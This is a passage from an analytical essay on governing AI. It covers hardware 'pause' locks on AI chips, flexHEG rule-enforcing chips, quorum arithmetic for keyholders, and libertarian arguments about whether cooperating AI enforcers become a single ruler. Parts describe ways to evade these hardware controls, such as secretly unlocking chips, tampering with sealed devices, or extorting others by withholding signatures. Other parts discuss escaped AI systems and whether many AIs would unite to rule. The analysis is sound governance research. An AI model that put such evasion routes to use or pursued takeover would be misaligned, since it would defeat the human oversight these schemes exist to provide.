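A similar rule might help people in a closed community. In return for access to foreign banks, its leaders could agree that outsiders will choose some members at random each year and meet them across the border. If someone does not appear, the banks would freeze the leaders' money until she does, without outsiders having to prove that she is a captive. But the leaders could still keep her children at home to make sure she returns and says the right things.

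### A pause button for AI chips

Hardware could carry out part of an agreement without relying on anyone to comply. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin says he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough. The cut would give people time to prepare if AI systems close to superintelligence began acting dangerously.

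Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a secure chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives fresh signatures each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on every device or on none, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines and spare another's. Inspectors could check devices at random. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

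Any one of the three bodies can stop AI by doing nothing, so stopping it doesn't require the agreement that collective action usually needs. A government also cannot easily exempt its own military from this arrangement, although it could from a law.

The same feature makes accidental shutdowns likely. Suppose each body has a 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a strike, a cyberattack or an unrelated quarrel. The chance of getting through a year without an interruption is 0.99 to the power of 156, or about 21 per cent. If the failure rate were 0.1 per cent, that chance would be about 86 per cent. A grace period of a few weeks would help, but it would also delay a real pause.

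Buterin describes the pause as a stopgap. He expects that what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The lock would also do little against a small group that already has a dangerous model and a few ordinary computers.

### Chips that check the rules

A more elaborate proposal, called flexHEG, would let chips verify and enforce particular rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, based on a concept from David Dalrymple. A tamper-proof case would hold an AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor and control everything going in and out. If someone broke into the case, the device would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the AI chip.

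The second processor could prove that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. It could also block forbidden computations. Its software would expire, perhaps every three months, so owners would have to install updates with the current rules.

Rivals would have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if the two gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, rising to 99 per cent for 5,000. Nobody has yet built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends developing simpler licensing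 methods in parallel.

States could use such chips only to verify one another's conduct, or also to enforce shared rules. Under verification alone, a state can break the agreement suddenly, but the others can respond just as fast. Enforced rules are harder to break, but a state that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while the rules still constrained everyone else. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the dangers that led to the agreement.

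Enforced rules also need someone to update them. If every approver has to sign a new rule, the one most willing to take risks limits how strict it can be, which is another version of Anarchia's lowest-dike problem. Expiring software also makes extortion possible, because an approver could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. An approver that had secretly unlocked its own chips could shut down everyone else's by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. But some approvers might then agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old, looser ones for their own data centres.

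### Choosing a quorum

The number of signatures required, or quorum, determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose five keyholders control a mechanism that acts only when enough of them sign. If each is corrupt one time in ten, independently of the others, a misuse succeeds when the corrupt ones can reach the quorum alone. The chance of this under three-of-five is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

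If each keyholder instead wrongly refuses to sign one time in ten when action is needed, the same method gives the chance that too few will sign.

| Signatures needed | Misuse succeeds | Needed action is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures treats misuse and failure to act as equally bad. Requiring all five makes sense if misuse would be far worse, as when the keys authorize an attack. Under Buterin's pause, the chips need signatures to keep running, so requiring all of them makes a dangerous system very unlikely to continue, but also makes it very likely that someone will stop a safe one.

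A designer can set different quorums for different decisions. If new rules need five signatures but extending the old ones needs only three, a harmful new rule has a 0.001 per cent chance of passing, and the chips have a 0.9 per cent chance of shutting down by mistake. But there is also a 41 per cent chance that someone blocks a rule that everyone needs.

These figures depend on the keyholders being independent. As with monitors that share a blind spot, a single forged report could mislead all five, and then no quorum would prevent misuse. A keyholder may also refuse out of loyalty. The Security Council's permanent members have something like a five-of-five lock, and the chance that a violator's ally among them refuses may be close to 100 per cent.

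A three-of-five rule would let the others act despite such an ally, but major powers may not accept it. Aarne and Petrie point out that the other members could write a rule that slows the kind of chip or model that one state mainly uses. A state with that much to lose will probably demand a veto before it joins. It might accept a lower quorum if it were unsure whether it would be outvoted or be trying to restrain another state.

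### Several hands on the switch

Hobbes objected to divided power because nobody could settle a quarrel between those who shared it. Buterin's pause needs no judge, because the chips stop if the keyholders disagree. The keyholders have final authority over whether the locked chips run, but they fall well short of the other conditions for sovereignty. They cannot single out one rival's machines, command troops or make laws, and a state with its own chip factories could build chips without the lock. One keyholder could still try to extort concessions on trade or territory by refusing to sign.

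A quorum that can rewrite the rules has much more power, especially if it can also license individual devices. It could disable an opponent's chips while its own members' chips kept working. If AI did most of the world's work, this would be close to deciding who may have an economy or an army. To limit this power, Aarne and Petrie propose that small groups of chips could always run whatever their owners chose, which they compare to a bill of rights. They would also exempt personal devices and accept a licence from any one of several major states, so disabling someone's chips would require all of those states to refuse a licence.

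Outsiders' best protection is their ability to leave the scheme and make their own chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that can make its own chips could gradually withdraw, and that the others would have time to react. But they mention that countries could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. That would make the agreement much harder to break, but it would also let the keyholders decide whether a rival could ever form. If the keyholders stayed united, nobody outside the quorum could override or remove them.

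## Whether cooperating enforcers turn into a single ruler

A quorum of enforcers that acts together and that nobody outside can remove is a sovereign, even if none of its members wanted to rule. Libertarian writers have argued for fifty years about whether any group of enforcers that cooperates well would become one. They were mostly discussing the anarcho-capitalist proposal to have competing private firms supply police and courts, but their arguments apply to AI enforcers with few changes.

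### Nozick's three paths to a dominant agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick begins with people who have no government. They first form associations whose members all come to each other's aid, but this soon becomes tiresome because everybody is always on call. An association also cannot stay out of its members' quarrels, since an aggressor could then join several associations and be safe from all of them. Associations therefore adopt procedures for deciding who is in the right, and specialists begin to sell protection.

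Sooner or later, a client of one agency accuses a client of another and the two agencies disagree about who is right. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering:

1. The agencies fight and one of them always wins. The loser's clients move to the winner.
2. Each agency wins the fights near its own headquarters. Clients on the wrong side of the line move house or change agency, and the line becomes a border.
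3. The agencies are evenly matched, and either grow tired of fighting or see in advance that it would never end. They agree to accept the rulings of a third judge or court.

He concludes that on each path nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system that settles disputes and enforces rights. This system is very like a minimal state, though nobody planned it.

Other markets don't usually end this way. A second-best grocer can stay in business for years, but Nozick points out that the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. Suppose agency A beats agency B whenever they clash, and people get into disputes at random. A client of B is then badly protected in 55 per cent of her disputes if A has 55 per cent of all clients, and in 90 per cent if A has 90 per cent. Each client who leaves B for A makes protection worse for those who stay.

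The first two paths depend on the premise that customers seek out the stronger agency. The third depends on the premise that agencies become parts of one system when they accept a common court. This second premise matters most for a polycentric order of AI enforcers, because supporters of such an order hope that the enforcers will take the third path.

### Does a common court make one system?

The economist Murray Rothbard attacked that premise in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, republished by Mises Daily. He argued that two sides in a dispute need only one outsider to settle it, and can pick a different one for the next dispute. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote, and nobody thought of them as a single court. He also thought agencies would rarely fight, since war is expensive and frightens customers away, and that they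 would sign arbitration agreements before any dispute arose. He saw no reason for large protection agencies to be more efficient than small ones.

Rothbard is right that accepting an arbitrator doesn't create a ruler. Two AI enforcers that let a third decide a dispute have not given it power to override them. But his evidence that such arrangements can last without a state is weak. He cites American arbitrators, but American courts will enforce their awards, and Nozick had already suggested that people use state courts because only the state can enforce a judgment on someone who rejects it. Rothbard also cites the fairs of Champagne, where the counts may have done much of the enforcing, and early Ireland, which had competing schools of jurists but also many minor kings.

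According to Libertarianism.org's guide to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the two men agreed that honest agencies could use force to suppress an outlaw agency that sold protection to criminals. This point matters more than either seems to have realised. A plural order needs this power to deal with a small group preparing an attack, or with anyone who shelters it, but agencies that can act together against an outlaw might also act together against an honest competitor.

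### The paradox of cooperation

The economist Tyler Cowen made this objection in 1992. *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan 1993) explains it clearly. A supermarket can ignore other supermarkets, but a bank is of little use if other banks refuse its cheques. Cowen calls industries like banking network industries, and thinks protection is one of them, because nobody wants an agency whose decisions the other agencies ignore.

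Cartels normally break down when members secretly undercut the agreed price or when new firms enter the market. A network can prevent both by expelling members who cheat and refusing to deal with newcomers, because a firm shut out of the network will lose its customers. Cowen and the economist Daniel Sutter generalised the point in 1999 as the "paradox of cooperation", meaning that a society that is good at cooperating can do so for bad purposes as well as good ones.

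Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, describe how exclusion might work. A new agency called Young Guns enters a market where the existing agencies form a network and settle their disputes by arbitration. The members agree not to arbitrate with Young Guns and never to back down in a dispute with it. Young Guns must either fight constantly or keep backing down, and its customers will tolerate neither for long. The network could also control its own members by threatening to expel them. If one agency let its clients use drugs and the rest wanted prohibition, a two-thirds vote might be enough to make it change its laws.

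A pact of this kind could also take away residents' ability to leave. Enforcers who compete for residents have a reason to treat them well, but they would all face less pressure to do so if each agreed to return anyone who fled from another. The American states made such a pact in 1787, when their constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. In a polycentric order with the same rule, every other jurisdiction would have to return a woman who escaped from a closed community.

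Cowen and Sutter's modern example is American college sport. Universities formed the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football, which required common rules and a way to identify schools that broke them. In 1952 the association began punishing members that paid their players. A rival association existed but did not break this cartel. Since Cowen and Sutter wrote, antitrust lawsuits have forced the association to let universities pay athletes. That remedy came from state-backed courts, which a plural order would not have.

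### Why a boycott of criminals is easier than a cartel

David Friedman, another economist and a leading anarcho-capitalist, replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Friedman argued that outlaw agencies would fail without anyone suppressing them, because they would have to settle every dispute by force and would lose their customers. He also expected there to be too many agencies for a cartel to be practical. Cowen answered that an outlaw agency might attract customers by promising never to hand over the guilty. This is doubtful, since the promise would attract the customers who started the most fights.

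His answer about numbers is stronger. Many police forces exist today, but they work together, so the important number is how many independent sources of final arbitration there are. Even a judge with no means of enforcement can be such a source. If thousands of traders consult one judge's record of unpaid judgments, as in the law-merchant model, whoever controls that record can decide who can trade.

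Friedman also thought that soldiers' own attitudes are mostly what prevents a military coup, and that businessmen want power less than politicians do. Cowen saw little difference in temperament between businessmen and politicians. AI enforcers' restraint would depend on how their developers had trained them.

Caplan replies by distinguishing boycotts that benefit the boycotter from boycotts that harm him. An agency has its own reason to avoid an outlaw, who may rob it or kill its staff. It has no such reason to avoid an honest newcomer who offers good terms, and loses a profitable deal if it does. In *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, Caplan and Stringham (2003) developed this into a distinction between self-enforcing arrangements and those that are not. Agencies would keep the peace because each gains by it, while a cartel would need a further way to punish members who broke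 the agreement.

Cowen and Sutter accept that a cartel takes more organisation than arbitration does, but they argue that arbitration needs more than a rule like driving on the right, which everyone follows as soon as they know it. A network has to decide who belongs, who may arbitrate, what rules apply and when to expel a member. A network that can do this has most of what a cartel needs. They add that shutting out a newcomer differs from fixing prices, because an agency that backs down to the newcomer may lose customers to members that stand firm.

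The merchant guilds of medieval Europe, which Caplan and Stringham cite as support, show how even a boycott with a good purpose may need organisation. If a prince seized a merchant's goods, other merchants could stop trading in the prince's city. But as trade fell, the few who kept coming became more valuable to the prince, so he had good reason to treat them well. This made breaking the boycott tempting, whereas in Greif's account of the Maghribis, breaking a boycott exposed a merchant to fraud. The guilds held boycotts together by threatening to expel anyone who broke them. Many guilds later used the same organisation to keep competitors out.

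### What verification does to the distinction

AI enforcers could watch each other much more closely than guild members did. Suppose an agency can gain 5 by dealing with someone whom the network has told it to shun, and expulsion would cost it 40. If p is the chance that the network finds out, the agency obeys when

40 × p > 5,

which means that p has to exceed 12.5 per cent.

Dealing with an outlaw also exposes the agency to theft or worse. If the expected loss from that is 6, the agency would stay away even if nobody were watching. When p is below 12.5 per cent, the agencies therefore boycott outlaws but can't hold a cartel together, which is the case Caplan and Stringham have in mind. If AI systems that read every member's contracts and logs raise p to 60 per cent, the expected penalty for dealing with an honest newcomer is 24, and the cartel holds too.

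According to Econlib (2007), self-enforcing agreements seldom work in very large groups because it is hard for people to see who is breaking the rules and to punish them. Supporters of a plural order hope that AI will remove this limit, but if it does, it will also remove it for cartels.

Caplan thought protection agencies would form a weak network with little power over its members, and his reasons were sensible for ordinary policing. Most crime is local, so an agency in Los Angeles would seldom deal with one in Boston. Cases differ, so a central system would save little effort. The network would mainly introduce agencies to each other, without owning anything they all needed, and its rules would come from long tradition. An agency cheating on a cartel would also be harder to spot than one using violence.

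Little of this applies to AI enforcement. An engineered pathogen or an escaped AI system threatens every region at once. Enforcers would probably share chip registers, screening databases and verification tools, and a member that lost access to them might be unable to do its job. Governments and companies would have to write the rules from scratch. An AI enforcement network would therefore have much more power over its members than the one Caplan imagined.

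The distinction between self-enforcing peace and a cartel is still logically valid, but AI makes it much less useful in practice. How useful it remains depends on who can see the records. If only the enforcers can inspect one another, verification mostly helps them collude. If customers, courts and journalists can also see that the network has rejected a qualified newcomer, they can object and perhaps take their business elsewhere. Caplan's suggestion of competing networks, like Visa and Mastercard, also offers some protection. An American-led network and a Chinese-led one would have trouble punishing each other for admitting refugees, although they might still agree not to admit them if both found that convenient.

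In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers and with Caplan that the network effects might be weak. But he thought even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off. As a compromise, he proposed letting private firms make and enforce law while a central government broke up cartels and defended the country. He hoped public opinion would hold the government to those two tasks. The AI equivalent would be a night watchman that polices the other enforcers, and it would have to be stronger than all of them together.

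### How Iceland's chieftains became subjects

Medieval Iceland is the favourite historical example in this debate. The encyclopedia entry *Friedman, David* says Friedman's research on Iceland gave anarcho-capitalists arguably the best historical example of the system they want.

Norse settlers in Iceland founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. The country had laws and courts but no king, army or police. The law recognised 36 chieftaincies at first and 39 from about 965. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, share or leave to an heir. Farmers had to follow a chieftain, but they could choose which one and could switch once a year.

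A court could convict a man, but whoever won the case had to carry out the sentence. If a killer refused to pay compensation, the court could outlaw him, which made it illegal to shelter him and legal for anyone to kill him. Someone too weak to pursue a claim could transfer it to a stronger man, who might keep part or all of the proceeds. Even a poor man's right to sue therefore had some value, provided that a powerful neighbour wanted it.

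The arrangement lasted about 330 years. From 1097 Icelanders paid a tithe, part of which went to the owners of churches, many of them chieftains. Followers could not withhold this income by choosing another leader. A few families gradually collected chieftaincies, and by about 1220 half a dozen of them held most of the country. Where one family owned every chieftaincy in a district, farmers could no longer choose a leader from outside that family. The families then fought each other for control, while King Haakon of Norway recruited several of their leaders as his own men. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as king and agreed to pay him tax.

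The ending looks much like Nozick's first two paths, with winners absorbing losers and districts becoming territories. It also gives Cowen some support, because the law fixed the number of chieftaincies and the only way to enter the market was to acquire an existing one. But consolidation took three centuries and needed a foreign king to complete it. Friedman estimated in 1979 that fighting killed about 350 people in the system's last 52 years, out of a population of perhaps 70,000. That is about one person in 10,000 each year, roughly the American murder rate when he wrote. On his reading, the system remained fairly peaceful even while it was collapsing.

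Historians disagree about much of this. Icelanders wrote most of the sagas, and the surviving copies of their laws, long after the early period those texts describe. Jesse Byock has portrayed chieftains as advocates who competed for farmers' support, while others doubt that a farmer could safely desert a powerful neighbour. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson thinks there were originally 50 or 60 chieftaincies and that power began to concentrate in the eleventh century, well before the tithe. If he is right, free competition lasted for much less time than the assembly. Historians also differ on how much of the concentration of power the Norwegian king caused and how much he merely exploited.

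### Agents who submitted to a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents would leave a state of nature as Hobbes described. Each day the agents in their simulation chose whether to farm, trade or fight one another for food and land, and their main motive was to survive. At first they fought freely. They then began submitting to others, until all recognised one absolute sovereign and a largely peaceful society followed.

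This simulation is now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than two years old and had certainly been trained on text about Hobbes, whose theory the researchers built the simulation to test. Agents could submit to a stronger agent but had no comparable option for founding a court of equals, as on Nozick's third path. The result shows that agents can end up under a sovereign when the rules allow it. Later simulations with other rules have produced different results. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues let 30 agents change groups, and the agents never settled permanently under one centre, even when they began under one, although the rules forced victims of exploitation to leave.

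### Scale, copying and shared suppliers

Iceland's chieftains fought with much the same weapons, and none of them could copy his followers. AI changes both conditions.

Rothbard asked why protection should have economies of scale. Protection by human guards may have few, but a developer has to pay to train an AI model before the first client uses it. Suppose training costs 1,000 and serving each client costs 1. An agency with 100 clients has to charge each of them 11 to cover its costs, while an agency with 1,000 clients can charge 2. The larger agency can win the smaller one's clients without using force. Open-weight models reduce this advantage because a newcomer can use one without paying to train it. But if that model is older, the newcomer may still lose to a rival with the latest one.

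Copying lets a winning AI agency grow faster than a human one. A police company that takes over a rival's clients has to recruit officers, who may not be loyal. An AI agency can run more copies of the officers it already has, as long as it has enough chips and electricity. Nozick's spiral, in which the loser's customers switch to the winner, might then take weeks instead of generations.

There may also be fewer independent enforcers than there seem to be. Suppose ten governments each run an AI enforcer, but seven of them use models from one company. If that company can change the models through an update, it may control seven enforcers without conquering or bribing anyone. Further back in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips.

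Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* concedes that local institutions, however many there are, cannot undo the concentration of the most capable models in a few laboratories, but it argues that the institutions using those models can still restrain the companies that make them. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify a practice that relies on unsafe tools, an insurer can charge more, and a procurement officer can buy from another company. The companies would then have to satisfy many customers and could not capture them all. This answer is reasonable while the companies need customers, but it is much less useful against a company that has decided to rule with its own models instead of selling them.

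The supply chain provides another check, at least for now. The companies at its chokepoints are in different countries, so each government can obstruct the others but none can easily do without them. A company without an army also has to obey the state where it is based. Several parties can therefore veto AI enforcement, but none of them is sovereign. This check would disappear if one country learned to make everything itself, and fear of a veto gives countries a strong reason to try.

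### Would many AIs ever agree to rule?

In *The Many Kings Problem*, independent researcher Yooin Song argues instead that AI systems far more capable than people would never unite against humanity, because they could not agree on who has the final say. Song thinks more intelligence would only give them better arguments for their rival positions.

Part of the case rests on mathematical results about combining judgments. Suppose three enforcers must decide whether to open a closed community by force. They agree to act only if the community has blocked someone's exit and the treaty covers that community.

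| Enforcer | Exit blocked? | Treaty applies? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each enforcer's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for acting, and a majority still votes against acting. The theorems show that no method of combining judgments can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always avoid this kind of inconsistency.

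Groups deal with this problem by giving up one of the conditions. These enforcers could vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, or vote only on whether to act. A cartel can form without agreement about ultimate authority, as long as each member prefers its share of the gains to fighting. Song's argument also faces a form of Cowen's paradox, because AI systems that disagree too deeply to combine against people may also disagree too deeply to combine against a captor or a would-be ruler.

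Song acknowledges the further difficulty that developers can merge models or train one to imitate another, which might remove the differences between them with far less effort than defeating a rival faction would take. This is more than a remote possibility, because a few organisations develop most of the leading systems on overlapping infrastructure.

### When a plural order works too well

Suppose the enforcers avoid all these dangers, remaining independent and admitting newcomers, and still open every closed community, catch every attacker and stop every would-be ruler. Together they would probably still form a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which is so broad that even a shared moral code can meet it. Their order would prevent every threat to its own supremacy and control who may leave, who may kill and who may rule.

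The more reliably a polycentric order does the night watchman's job, the more it resembles a singleton. An order that often failed at that job would not meet the definition of a singleton, but only because some captors and attackers succeeded. The law without a central enforcer that Hadfield and Weingast describe could therefore be impossible to escape if it were enforced reliably enough.

The four conditions for sovereignty are more useful here, because they ask what a party can do to the others.

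| Condition | Night-watchman ASI | Closed cartel of enforcers | Open polycentric order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can override all others | Yes | Yes, jointly | Only while enough members agree |
| Has the last word on the rules | Depends on who interprets its mandate | Yes | Only while members follow the rulings |
| Can stop rivals from forming | Yes | Yes | Stops would-be rulers but admits new enforcers |
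| Others cannot remove it | Very nearly | Yes | Members can replace one another, though hardly the whole order |

A cartel of AI enforcers is in effect a single ruler with several members. An open order differs from it mainly in how it treats newcomers, and that difference is hard to preserve. A new AI enforcer strong enough to be useful may also be strong enough to try to take over, and the parties who judge its intentions would lose influence by admitting it. Their concern for safety can therefore be mixed with a wish to keep their position, as the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members to do without nuclear weapons. It has probably made the world safer, but it also protected a privileged club, which was India's stated reason for refusing to join.

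Enforcers would find it harder to disguise exclusion as safety if they published their entry tests and outsiders could check how they applied them. The existing enforcers would still have an interest in keeping the group small.

Having several enforcers instead of one protects people about whom the enforcers disagree. If six of ten enforcers would return a woman to the community she fled, she can live under one of the other four, as long as the six cannot force those four to send her back. Having more than one enforcer makes little difference to someone they all consider a violator.
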